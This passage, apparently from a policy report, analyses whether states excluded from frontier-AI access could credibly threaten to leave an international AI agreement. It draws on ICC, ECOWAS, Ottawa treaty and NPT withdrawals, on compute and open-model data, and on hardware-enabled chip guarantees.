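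Statements reaffirming ICC membership were not always reliable. The Coalition for the ICC's *AU Summit 2017* (2017) lists Namibia among the governments that had made one, but DIPublico reports that Namibia then declared it would leave in support of a collective withdrawal. Ssenyonjo, writing later that year, includes Namibia with Kenya and Uganda among the states that had threatened to give notice of withdrawal.

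More fundamentally, African governments did not share one grievance. Several had brought cases to the ICC themselves, and Jeangène Vilmer argues that some leaders saw it as a useful weapon against rebels. Others resented Kenya's attempt to turn a national problem into a continental one. Governments also lacked a good alternative to membership. Kasande, Gitari and Suma (2017) report in *AU Strategy for Collective Withdrawal from the ICC a Non-Starter* that the AU had adopted a treaty to give an African court similar powers, but after three years it had none of the fifteen ratifications it needed.

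The forty states should do better on this point because they would all be waiting for the same promised access, though their reasons for wanting it and their urgency might differ. A country that manages well with openly available models is in roughly Senegal's position, with little to gain from a dispute.

### Who left and who changed their minds

Of the three countries that gave notice, only Burundi left. Its exit took effect on 27 October 2017.

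The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election three weeks after his government gave notice of withdrawal, and his successor, Adama Barrow, cancelled the withdrawal in February 2017. The same month, a South African court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval before giving notice. South Africa revoked its notice on 7 March.

Neither reversal followed a concession. Immunity for sitting leaders, the first of the committee's three demands, was still on the AU's list of requests in January 2017. The court kept the two members because of an election and a judgment.

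The same accidents could defeat a threshold pledge. Suppose each of the forty states has an independent one-in-ten chance of dropping out before the pledge takes effect, because of a new government or a court ruling. On average, four would drop out. A pledge with a threshold of 35 fails if six or more do, which would happen about 21% of the time even if the incumbents did nothing. A pledge with a threshold of 25 fails only if at least sixteen drop out, which would almost never happen.

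The AU's threat therefore led to a modest rule change in 2013 and, as far as the evidence goes, little after that. The court's members also had less to offer than AI incumbents would. Nobody had promised African leaders immunity, so the members could refuse it without breaking a promise.

### The three Sahel states

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) together. All three had military governments, and ECOWAS had responded to their coups with sanctions. They announced their departure on 28 January 2024. JURIST's *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger leave ECOWAS, sparking justice concerns* (2025) reports that they accused the bloc of betraying its founding principles and acting under foreign influence. The bloc's treaty requires a year's notice, but the three said they would go "without delay", according to DW's *Niger* (2024).

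Four weeks later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, reopening borders, unfreezing assets and allowing trade and electricity supplies to resume. In its *Final Communique* (2024), ECOWAS also urged the three states to reconsider leaving and told officials to keep trying to persuade them. The bloc gave humanitarian reasons for lifting the sanctions, but according to Ghana News Agency's *West African bloc lifts sanctions on junta-led Niger* (2024), observers would probably see the move as appeasement.

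If it was a concession, it failed to keep the three countries in ECOWAS, and their exits took effect on 29 January 2025. ECOWAS had offered to let them return within six months (ECOWAS, 2025), but none did. On 17 October 2026 ministers from both sides met in Dakar and agreed to set up working groups on trade, security and other common interests. Olugbode (2026), in *West Africa*, describes a planned cooperation deal between ECOWAS and the three former members but gives no date for the next meeting.

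By the time the three states announced their exit, it was probably not a bargaining threat. They set no condition for staying, and they had already formed their own alliance, as allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) notes. They seem to have preferred leaving to staying on improved terms, even if they had been bargaining over sanctions and wanted more than ECOWAS offered. Incumbents would gain nothing by offering access to states with that preference.

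The aftermath supports the idea that leaving in a group softens retaliation. On the day of the exit, ECOWAS (2025) told its members to keep applying the bloc's trade terms to goods from the three countries, and to keep letting those countries' citizens travel and live in the region without visas, until further notice. The three therefore kept some of the main benefits of membership. ECOWAS said it acted out of regional solidarity and in the interest of the people, and closing borders would also have hurt its own members. The AI incumbents would be under less pressure to be generous, because they could stop selling chips to a distant country without disrupting life at home.

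### The mine ban treaty

Five European countries have left the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). Poland left last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reports that they were the first states to withdraw from the treaty and that all five cited the threat from Russia.

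These exits were even less like bargaining than the Sahel ones. The five wanted mines for protection from Russia, which has never joined the treaty, so the remaining members could not satisfy them by changing the treaty or keeping a promise. Within days of leaving, Poland announced plans to acquire 14.7 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing them in 2027. Campaigners have asked other governments to talk both countries out of it, so some bargaining is evidently still possible after an exit, over whether a state will do what the treaty had banned.

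The treaty has also kept attracting members, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon became the 162nd party in May 2026, when it acceded during an armed conflict. Incumbents could find this somewhat reassuring, but five countries leaving a treaty of more than 160 is a far smaller loss than forty leaving one of 42.

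The five European states and the three Sahel states seem not to have needed a threshold pledge. Each probably had enough reason to leave regardless of what its neighbours did, and nobody could easily offer it enough to stay. The forty would find it harder to leave together, because most of them would still prefer to stay if they got access, and the incumbents could offer them access one at a time.

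## What would incumbents lose if excluded states left an AI agreement?

The earlier examples assumed that the incumbents would lose 2 if a weak state left and 20 if an important one did. The real loss would depend mostly on how much computing power the state had, who operated it, and whether the state could get more after leaving.

### What a departure takes away

Incumbents would first notice the loss of inspections. To monitor a state that had left, they would have to rely on satellite images, spies and whatever the state chose to tell them. MIRI, a Californian research institute that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that even a harmless country outside an agreement is a burden, because members still have to pay to monitor it.

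A member state can also help stop chip smuggling by registering chips and prosecuting people who resell them. If it left the agreement, it could become a transit route for smuggled chips. The same worry led the United States to tighten its chip rules for Singapore and others in November. The incumbents could stop selling chips to a state that left, but they could not easily recover the ones it already had.

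The state would also be free to train models above the agreed limit, if it had enough chips, and would no longer have to help isolate developers who break the rules. MIRI worries that companies in member states would secretly move forbidden research to countries outside the agreement, and that researchers would move too. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants could matter.

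The agreement's global legitimacy is harder to value. An agreement with 42 parties looks like a global rule, but it would become a private deal if only the two incumbents remained. Losing that legitimacy would probably hurt the incumbents most when they wanted other countries to join sanctions against a dangerous developer. Incumbents that mainly wanted to restrain each other might not care much.

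Incumbents would also save something when a state left, because they would no longer pay to inspect it or owe it access, which cost them 6 per state in the earlier example.

### A state close to the frontier

If the United States and China are the incumbents, few excluded states are near the frontier. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the American think tank CNAS, reports that the two countries have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI and that their companies have developed nearly all of the top-ranked models. France, where the developer Mistral is based, and South Korea are perhaps the closest of the other states.

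An excluded state that left the agreement would probably not have a new model a month later. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom took about 73 days to do the main training of its A.X K1 model, in a project that lasted about four months. But inspectors would no longer be in the state, so the incumbents could not be sure whether it had begun a large training run.

Within two years the state could release several models and sell them to other excluded states, ending the incumbents' control over who gets access. The incumbents would mind this exit more than any other single state's. They could also respond with a fairly small concession, by giving that one state what it wanted.

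The danger to incumbents depends on how much computation the agreement lets members use to train a model. South Korea's A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each fragment of text, and it trained on about 10 trillion fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per fragment, or about 2 × 10^24 operations in total. That is twice the threshold in the certification proposal of 2023, but about one five-hundredth of the 10^27 limit in Forethought's draft treaty. Under the lower limit, leaving would free South Korea to train models that it can already build but the agreement would restrict. Under the higher limit, it would gain almost no freedom by leaving until it had far more chips, so incumbents could be fairly relaxed about its departure.

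### Large data centres but no leading developer

The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS tracks, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Countries like these could do some harm even without good laboratories of their own. Within a month of leaving, they could rent their chips to a foreign developer who wanted to avoid the agreement's limits, or let customers run dangerous models unsupervised.

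A departing state might host a forbidden training run over two years, but only with a great many chips. The Korean project used between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H200s would need between a year and eighteen months to reach 10^27 operations. A government-backed cluster in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 newer chips, which would need over a decade even if each were twice as fast as an H200. A state planning such a run would have to buy most of its chips before giving notice.

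A state that left might not control the data centres on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing power. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the value, though this is probably an underestimate. Washington could order American operators to record what customers do, or to cut some customers off.

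Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim over an operator does not guarantee control of its data centre. The host government could seize the building and hire someone else to run it. Still, the incumbents would worry more about a state whose own companies ran its data centres. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the dataset contains more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some of these may have a foreign operator that public sources did not name.

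### Little computing power

Most countries have hardly any advanced chips. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that an Oxford study found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and virtually no such computing power in more than 150. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the number at 33 and adds that only 24 had equipment for training AI. The researchers counted cloud companies' sites, so they may have missed private or military computers.

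*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, links a state's power to govern AI to the computing power on its territory. A state with no computing power also has very little to withhold from inspectors. If it left the agreement, the incumbents would probably notice no difference after a month. After two years, it might have become a stop on a smuggling route or the home of a laboratory that moved there to escape the rules. But a frontier data centre needs a lot of chips and electricity, so watching one poor country for signs of construction should be fairly easy. The incumbents might even welcome the departure, because they would owe access to one fewer state.

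### A large bloc of such states

Forty weak states together would still not match a frontier developer. If each had 100 advanced chips, they would have 4,000 in total, about as many as the single cluster in Abu Dhabi, but spread across forty countries. A month after a joint exit, the incumbents would have lost inspection rights in all forty and been publicly embarrassed, but the exit would not have brought a dangerous training run any closer.

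The losses would probably build up over two years. Smugglers would have forty more countries to choose from, and intelligence agencies would have to decide which ones to monitor less closely. A developer that the incumbents wanted to isolate could sell to all forty. MIRI expects companies bound by safety rules to complain about competitors who are not, and to lobby their governments against membership. In the hypothetical case, only the incumbents would remain members, so their own companies would ask them to relax the rules.

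If forty exits would hurt the incumbents far more than forty times as much as one, the reason is the extra monitoring and the lost legitimacy. Nobody seems to have measured either for an AI agreement, and incumbents that trusted their intelligence agencies could reasonably decide to let the forty states leave.

### Those who need access most can do least harm

The main weakness of a threat to leave is that the states close enough to the frontier to hurt the incumbents have the least need of the incumbents' models. A state with no chips or developers may need help badly, but the incumbents would lose almost nothing if it left. That state would also give up its claim to the promised access, along with any older models or chips that the incumbents were already supplying.

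States with some AI resources but not others have the best bargaining position. A country with large data centres run by its own companies, but no good model to run in them, needs access and can do some damage by leaving. A coalition would be much stronger with three or four such countries than with another twenty that have no chips. But the incumbents can see this too, so they would probably try to satisfy those three or four separately.

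### What could a state get elsewhere?

A state that left would probably rely on *open-weight* models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The research group Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best of these trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead was statistically significant. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

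The average gap was also 8 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines the results of many tests. The best score for a closed model in its table rose by about 12 points in the year to April 2026, so 8 points is closer to eight months of progress than to four. The estimates differ partly because the test for catching up is lenient and partly because the best score rises in jumps.

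The real gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones. It also notes that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

The results for cybersecurity are similar. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, an American government testing centre, called the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

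Models this far behind can still do a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. A ministry that wanted help with software or paperwork could probably manage with either.

But the state still needs chips to run them. MIRI expects the computing power of countries outside its proposed agreement to shrink gradually, because old chips wear out and the members would control the supply of new ones. Small models would reduce the effect of this loss. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips were a year or less behind the frontier.

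### Another supplier

The obvious alternative to American technology is Chinese technology. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* says African policymakers are reportedly negotiating with Huawei to convert data centres to Chinese-made chips. It also cites a New York Times report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips. A new supplier might want a similar promise, so a state that switched could end up depending on one country instead of another.

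If China were an incumbent, it might not be an alternative supplier. It might have promised not to supply states that left, or it might keep powerful models at home, as it was reportedly considering in July 2026. The agreement might also ban publishing the most dangerous models. A state that left could keep the open models it had already downloaded, but it would get no new ones.

States that left could still turn to Mistral or to South Korea, whose A.X K1 model is free to download and use commercially. But CNAS finds no alternative as comprehensive as what the United States offers, and it finds it hard to imagine a government computing project outside China that uses no American technology in the near term. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects CNAS tracks.

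### How quickly would it fall behind?

A state that left with a copy of the world's best model and never got a newer one would fall behind by 12 points a year. After a month it would be one point behind, which hardly anyone would notice. After two years it would be 24 points behind, the same as the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the state could keep downloading new open models, it might stay about 8 points behind for as long as developers kept publishing them at the present pace.

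It might also try to build its own industry. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat it as an open question how long a country would need to produce AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability, so any forecast of what a state could do alone within two years is a guess.

### Good open models weaken the complaint

Open models make it easier for a state to leave because they replace some of what the incumbents could take away. Suppose the incumbents sell a state an older model worth 4 and would stop if the state left. If the state can download an open model worth 8, it can leave without worrying about losing the older one.

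But the state can download the same open model without leaving the agreement. Suppose the promised frontier model is worth 10, the open model is worth 8, and what the state had before was worth 4. With the open model available, being denied the frontier model deprives the state of 2 instead of 6. The state has less to complain about, and other governments may wonder why it wants to abandon a safety agreement over so little. It would also find it harder to claim that its supreme interests were in danger.

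Cybersecurity is probably the best exception. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Governments defending hospitals and power stations may have only days to respond, so being six months behind an attacker's model could be serious.

### Could incumbents switch off the chips?

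The threat to leave would be much weaker if the incumbents could disable a departing state's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores a proposed technology called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and, in some versions, block forbidden work.

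In the mildest version, the second processor only provides evidence, so a state that left could stop sharing it and use its chips however it liked. In a stricter version, the chips enforce a set of rules, such as a limit on training, and no state can change the rules alone. The limit would still apply to those chips after a state left the treaty, so the state would have to make or buy other chips to exceed it.

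The version closest to an off switch uses *operating licences*. A chip stops working unless some authority regularly renews its licence, so the incumbents could disable a state's chips by refusing renewal. In the earlier example, a state whose chips stopped would not get the gain of 4 from freedom but would still lose 3 in trade and reputation, so leaving would be worth −3 instead of 1. Its threat to leave would therefore be less believable, and the incumbents would have less to fear from its exit.

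This would not work perfectly. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the case to resist every attack by an owner with unlimited access to it, at least initially, so they want inspectors to check chips at random. A state that had expelled the inspectors could keep attacking the case for as long as it needed. Large stocks of chips without the second processor would also remain in use.

### Would excluded states accept such chips?

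The excluded states would presumably want protection against having their chips switched off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. If the forty could issue licences as a group, the incumbents could not disable the group's chips.

The forty might also get a say over the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which the rules on every chip expire after perhaps three months. A few major states, called *approvers*, must all sign any new rules, but a majority of them can extend the old ones. Small states could act together as one approver. If the three approvers were the two incumbents and the forty as a group, the forty could block any new rule, but the incumbents could outvote them to extend the old ones.

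If extensions needed everyone's signature, the forty could stop AI chips worldwide, including those in the incumbents' own data centres. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to win a fairer share of the benefits. It would be far stronger than a threat to leave, so the incumbents would be unlikely to agree to it.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss *balance-of-power guarantees*, which would stop one state from getting too far ahead. A leading state could accept limits on training, give others a veto over new development, or share its models. Sharing could be set up so that a state can run the model privately on its own chips but cannot copy it elsewhere, and the developer cannot take it back.

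Irreversible sharing would solve part of the excluded states' problem, because a state could leave without losing the models it had already received. But incumbents would then have less reason to share models, since a state might still leave after receiving them.

Incumbents would much rather offer *sovereignty guarantees*, under which they keep their lead but promise not to use it to threaten others. They might promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The first promise would do little for a country with no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally, and neither promise would give the forty any models. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state which accepts such a guarantee could later be far behind and in a weaker position to demand more.

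They call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative. For now, incumbents would have to rely on ordinary methods such as stopping chip sales and instructing cloud companies. Even if incumbents had an off switch, they might hesitate to use it on a small country. The other excluded states would see that their own chips could be stopped too, and some would start looking for a different supplier.

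## Does leaving damage safety more than the incumbents' delay?

The losses counted so far were those of the incumbents. If a state leaves and somebody there builds a dangerous model, countries that took no part in the dispute could suffer too, including the other excluded states. But a long delay can also be dangerous, and a government that cares about safety should compare the two risks before it leaves.

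### How each could lead to disaster

The most direct danger of an exit is that inspectors can no longer monitor a developer who was already close to building something dangerous. They could still inspect the other 41 parties, but that would not help if the disaster came from the state that left.

Other states might also copy the leaver. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research on Brexit suggesting that this depends on how the remaining members respond. Leaving looks more attractive to others if the members accommodate the leaver, but if they refuse, its troubles discourage imitators, as Britain's economic losses seem to have done in the rest of the European Union. Incumbents who fear imitation therefore have a reason to be harsh, even if a friendlier approach would make it easier to see what the leaver is doing.

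An exit could also reduce trust between the incumbents. Each might suspect the other of moving forbidden research to the departing state's data centres, and start preparing for a race.

Delay probably damages safety more slowly than leaving does. Pretorius and Sauer note that when members would lose too much by leaving and see no use in complaining, they may turn to passive resistance. In an AI agreement, a government might take weeks to answer an inspector's letter, or stop prosecuting chip smugglers because it saw no reason to help the incumbents. It would be hard to prove that such a government had broken the rules.

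A state that no longer expects access also has more reason to develop its own model. If it wants to keep importing chips, it will do this secretly and stay in the agreement. That is worse than an open exit in one respect, because the incumbents would know to watch a state that had left. But inspectors would still be in the country and might find the project.

Finally, delay can make the agreement harder to update. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the training limit will have to come down, but states that feel cheated over the first bargain may not agree to lower it.

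### When access is itself dangerous

The incumbents can reply that some delay protects everyone, including the states that are waiting. A model that finds weaknesses in a power station's software helps attackers as well as defenders, and every new customer adds another chance of misuse. If the model is that dangerous, a state that forces early delivery makes itself less safe.

The argument that leaving damages safety more than the incumbents' delay does is stronger for AI than for nuclear disarmament. An AI incumbent that delays access may keep a dangerous capability from spreading, while a nuclear-weapon state that delays disarmament keeps dangerous weapons in existence.

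Even so, the history of the NPT gives outsiders reasons to be suspicious. According to Pretorius and Sauer, the nuclear-weapon states explain slow disarmament by saying the world is not yet safe enough for it. South Africa and several scholars have dismissed a US initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, as an excuse for setting conditions that nobody can meet. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, writes that the nuclear-weapon states have implicitly promised for over fifty years to disarm "when the conditions are right", and that they are now helping to ensure the conditions never will be. Pilat (2020), in *A World Without the NPT Redux*, is more sympathetic, and thinks the American initiative could help prepare for arms control when relations improve. It is hard to tell who is right from what the governments do, because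 a government sincerely waiting for a safer world and one that never intended to disarm could both hold talks and keep their weapons.

With AI, the incumbents also have most of the evidence. To prove that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they might have to reveal how. Their officials could sincerely worry about misuse while knowing that the delay also preserves their country's lead, and they might not be able to say which concern led to the delay.

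Outsiders can probably learn more from the exceptions incumbents make than from their explanations. In 2005 the United States agreed to supply civilian nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the NPT. Pretorius and Sauer consider this a violation of the treaty's supply rules. Hanson adds that Australia is the first non-nuclear state allowed to receive weapons-grade material to power submarines, and thinks the United States and Britain would probably deny such a deal to non-Western states. These exceptions suggest that incumbents give more weight to friendship than to risk when they decide who gets access.

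An excluded state could similarly check whether the incumbents were also withholding the delayed model from their own companies and closest allies. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 was aimed at foreigners, so it would not have reassured such a state much. But this test can mislead, because a government may honestly believe that foreign customers are more likely to misuse a model or harder to punish if they do.

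### Do organisations survive when members leave?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested whether withdrawals shorten the lives of international organisations. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counted as dead if it had fewer than three member states, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its headquarters, unless another organisation replaced or absorbed it.

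They used *survival models* to estimate how a state's announcement that it would withdraw changed the chance that the organisation would die in the following year. The main models allowed for region, size, purpose and the two world wars, and covered the 485 organisations with enough data.

The study found no statistically significant link between withdrawals in general and the death of an organisation. It treats this as support for the view that an average exit doesn't kill an organisation. But the result might equally mean that there were too few deaths to detect an effect, since only 7% of them came after any withdrawal. The estimates imply that the risk of death is about 1.6 times as high after a withdrawal, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 60% fall to a sixfold rise.

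They also found no clear link when several members left. But in their data, no more than five states announced their departure from the same organisation in one year, and the leavers rarely made up more than 30% of the members. In the invented AI agreement, forty of 42 members would leave. The organisation would then be dead by the study's definition because only the two incumbents would remain, even though the treaty would still bind them. The researchers removed two small organisations from their data because a withdrawal and a death were practically the same event there.

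Exits by founding members did raise the risk of an organisation dying, to about five times its usual level, with a plausible range of about 1.4 to 20 times. Only about 0.7% of organisations died per year on average, so even five times the usual risk is less than 4% a year. The forty would count as founders if they had signed at the start. It is also unclear how often the founders' exits caused the deaths. The United States and Brazil, two founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its new treaty in 1982, and the council died in 1990. By then new technology and excess supply had made it almost impossible to keep tin prices up, which would have been a problem even if the two countries had stayed.

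Of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived and five eventually died. The model's estimate of the risk of death after these exits is practically zero, which is hard to believe and probably means that none of the five died in the next year. The authors suggest that some powerful states return after reforms, and that in other cases the remaining members cooperate more closely. The UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. The agency cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms.

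The study's "powerful" category includes the three largest economies in any organisation, so some excluded states would probably qualify. But in an extra test, exits helped an organisation survive only when the state later returned. Permanent exits were associated with a somewhat higher risk of the organisation dying, though the evidence was weak.

An agreement's survival is a poor measure of safety. Japan's departure in 2019 did little harm to the International Whaling Commission, which survived with its remaining members more united against whaling. But Japan no longer had to obey the commission's ban on commercial whaling, so its exit may have done a good deal of harm to whales.

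One AI developer might cause a disaster that affects everyone, whereas one whaling country can kill only a limited number of whales. An AI agreement could therefore survive with 41 of its 42 members and still fail completely if the state that left built the model the agreement was meant to prevent. An agreement could also collapse without much danger if its former members had few chips or kept to its limits voluntarily.

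### The NPT: decades of complaint, one exit

The incumbents' delay resembles the slow pace of nuclear disarmament, so the NPT offers some evidence of what happens when states wait a long time for others to keep a promise. Many states had doubts from the start, and when the United Nations voted on the treaty in 1968, a quarter of the members voted against it or abstained.

In 1995, the parties could have kept some pressure on the nuclear-weapon states by refusing to make the treaty permanent, but after heavy American lobbying they extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promised further efforts to reduce their arsenals, and the parties set a 1996 deadline for concluding a nuclear test ban treaty. The test ban treaty exists but is still not in force. The parties agreed on thirteen disarmament steps in 2000 and 64 actions in 2010, but Pretorius and Sauer complain that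 promises from all three conferences have gone unfulfilled.

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review how it is working. In 2015, 2022 and 2026 they could not agree on a final document. The immediate cause each time was a dispute over something other than delayed disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it.

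Disarmament still caused serious anger in 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about a great deal, but according to Flatoff and Kimball, they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes even that draft as a significant weakening of earlier promises, and suggests that something else would probably have made the conference fail if Iran had not.

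Yet only North Korea has left the treaty. Chatham House calls the treaty's record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons impressive, since far fewer countries have them than analysts feared in the 1960s. Of the four countries that have acquired them since 1967, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. So more than fifty years of delay seem to have done little visible damage to members' restraint.

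One likely reason is that non-nuclear states benefit from one another's restraint. Pilat argues that governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons mainly based on whether the weapons would make them safer, and that the NPT reassures them that their neighbours are not building any. They get that reassurance even if the nuclear-weapon states never disarm.

Excluded states would get a similar benefit from an AI agreement, so many of them might put up with a long delay. But waiting would probably be harder than under the NPT, because their economies may come to need frontier AI.

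The damage may also come late. After the third failure, L'Orient Today reported experts' concern that some non-nuclear states might question whether non-proliferation was still the best guarantee of their security. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* argues that the perceived imbalance between the two groups' duties erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis does. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) criticizes governments for still praising the treaty but doing too little to support it. None of this shows that a wave of exits is coming, but it does make the past fifty quiet years weaker evidence about the next ten than they might seem.

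### The case for leaving together

Doyle (2017) argues in *A Moral Argument for the Mass Defection of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* that non-nuclear states should leave the NPT in large numbers. In earlier work that Pretorius and Sauer draw on, he worried that states become complicit if they stay while others ignore their disarmament promises. He compared leaving to civil disobedience and preferred a public, collective exit by states that would continue to refuse nuclear weapons.

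Doyle asks when non-nuclear states would conclude that leaving is both morally permissible and likely to work, a question repeated in a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. A state that has waited years for others to keep a promise may be entitled to leave long before leaving is likely to work.

Pretorius and Sauer think the NPT's discontented members no longer need to keep it going. North Korea looked like a rogue when it left by itself. But they expect that if a large group of states with clean inspection records left in protest over disarmament, the shame would fall on the nuclear-armed states instead. The leavers could rely on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. 122 states voted for it when negotiations ended.

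One of the critics' two main objections is that states leaving the NPT would give up the only legal promise of disarmament they have. Pretorius and Sauer answer that states that stay help to legitimise the nuclear arsenals they object to. That may be so, but giving up a weak legal claim only makes sense if leaving puts more pressure on the nuclear-weapon states than the claim did. It is hard to be confident that leaving would do so, because the United States, Britain and France have said they will never sign the 2017 treaty.

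The other objection is that more countries would get nuclear weapons. Pretorius and Sauer expect most leavers to remain non-nuclear and suggest transferring their inspection agreements to the newer treaty. They accept that some states might build weapons, but say this should be seen in the context of the NPT's lost legitimacy and not as a result of the exits. This may be a fair point about blame, but a new arsenal would be just as dangerous whoever was at fault. And if a state would not have built one without the exits, the exits helped to cause it.

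They also acknowledge that hardly any government officially supports leaving. One reason is fear of the consequences, and Pilat describes at some length what those might be.

### What the world might lose without the NPT

If the NPT failed, Pilat would not expect a sudden rush to build bombs. Support for non-proliferation would last for a time, and the IAEA, which is older than the treaty, would continue to exist. But the NPT would no longer require states to accept inspections. Older agreements would still cover some nuclear material and facilities, but they would leave large amounts of material uncovered.

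Governments that were unsure about their neighbours might then start *hedging*, which means acquiring the ability to build a bomb quickly without building one. Pilat names Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey, South Korea and Japan as countries whose neighbours might soon become worried. He thinks attacks on nuclear sites could become more likely, and that countries exporting nuclear technology would find it harder to hold one another to common rules. The existing nuclear powers would also be reluctant to cut their arsenals while new rivals might be appearing.

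He also doubts that the 2017 treaty could take over. It requires members to keep their basic inspection agreements, but those agreements rest on the NPT. More importantly, most of the nuclear activity that inspectors now monitor is in countries that oppose the 2017 treaty. Pretorius and Sauer cite the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, who says its inspection rules are stronger than what the NPT requires. Even if Kmentt is right, those rules are of little use in countries that have not accepted them.

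Pilat's paper warns of what could happen, though he finds a catastrophic failure of the NPT extremely difficult to imagine. His background is also relevant, because he works at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and advised the American delegation in 1995. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published the paper with support from France, another nuclear-weapon state, but the views are his own.

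Pretorius and Sauer disagree with Pilat partly because they imagine different exits. Pretorius and Sauer are mostly thinking of countries with no interest in nuclear weapons, while Pilat imagines that the treaty has stopped working for everyone. If only the first group left, Japan and South Korea would still have their NPT duties, and much of the harm Pilat describes would not follow. If those exits brought down the whole treaty, countries with far more ability to build a bomb would be free to reconsider building one. They mainly disagree, then, about whether harmless states can leave without releasing more dangerous ones from the treaty. Nobody can be very sure, because there has been only one withdrawal to study.

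The forty states could face the same problem if their exit persuaded the incumbents to drop their own limits. They could reduce the danger by promising to keep the training limit among themselves after leaving and to check compliance with their own inspectors, much as Pretorius and Sauer want states that leave the nuclear treaty to keep refusing the bomb. But the incumbents would then have less to fear from the exit, so the threat would be weaker.

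### An example with equal harm

Suppose that a disaster caused by an exit would be exactly as bad as one caused by delay. Let p be the chance that a state leaves, and r the chance that its exit would then lead to disaster. Let w be the chance of disaster that delay adds, after subtracting any danger it prevents by keeping a risky model from spreading. All the figures are invented and cover the same few years. The danger from a possible exit is greater than the danger from delay if

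p × r > w.

If p is 0.2, r is 0.05 and w is 0.02, the possible exit adds a 1% chance of disaster and delay adds 2%, so delay is the greater danger. But if r is 0.3, the possible exit adds 6%, three times as much as delay. The two are equal when r is 0.1.

Much therefore depends on which country might leave. An r of 0.05 might be reasonable for a country with modest computing power, and an r of 0.3 for one close to the frontier. But a country close to the frontier needs the incumbents' models less, so it may also be less likely to leave over access. If its chance of leaving were only 0.05, its possible exit would add 1.5%, slightly less than delay would.

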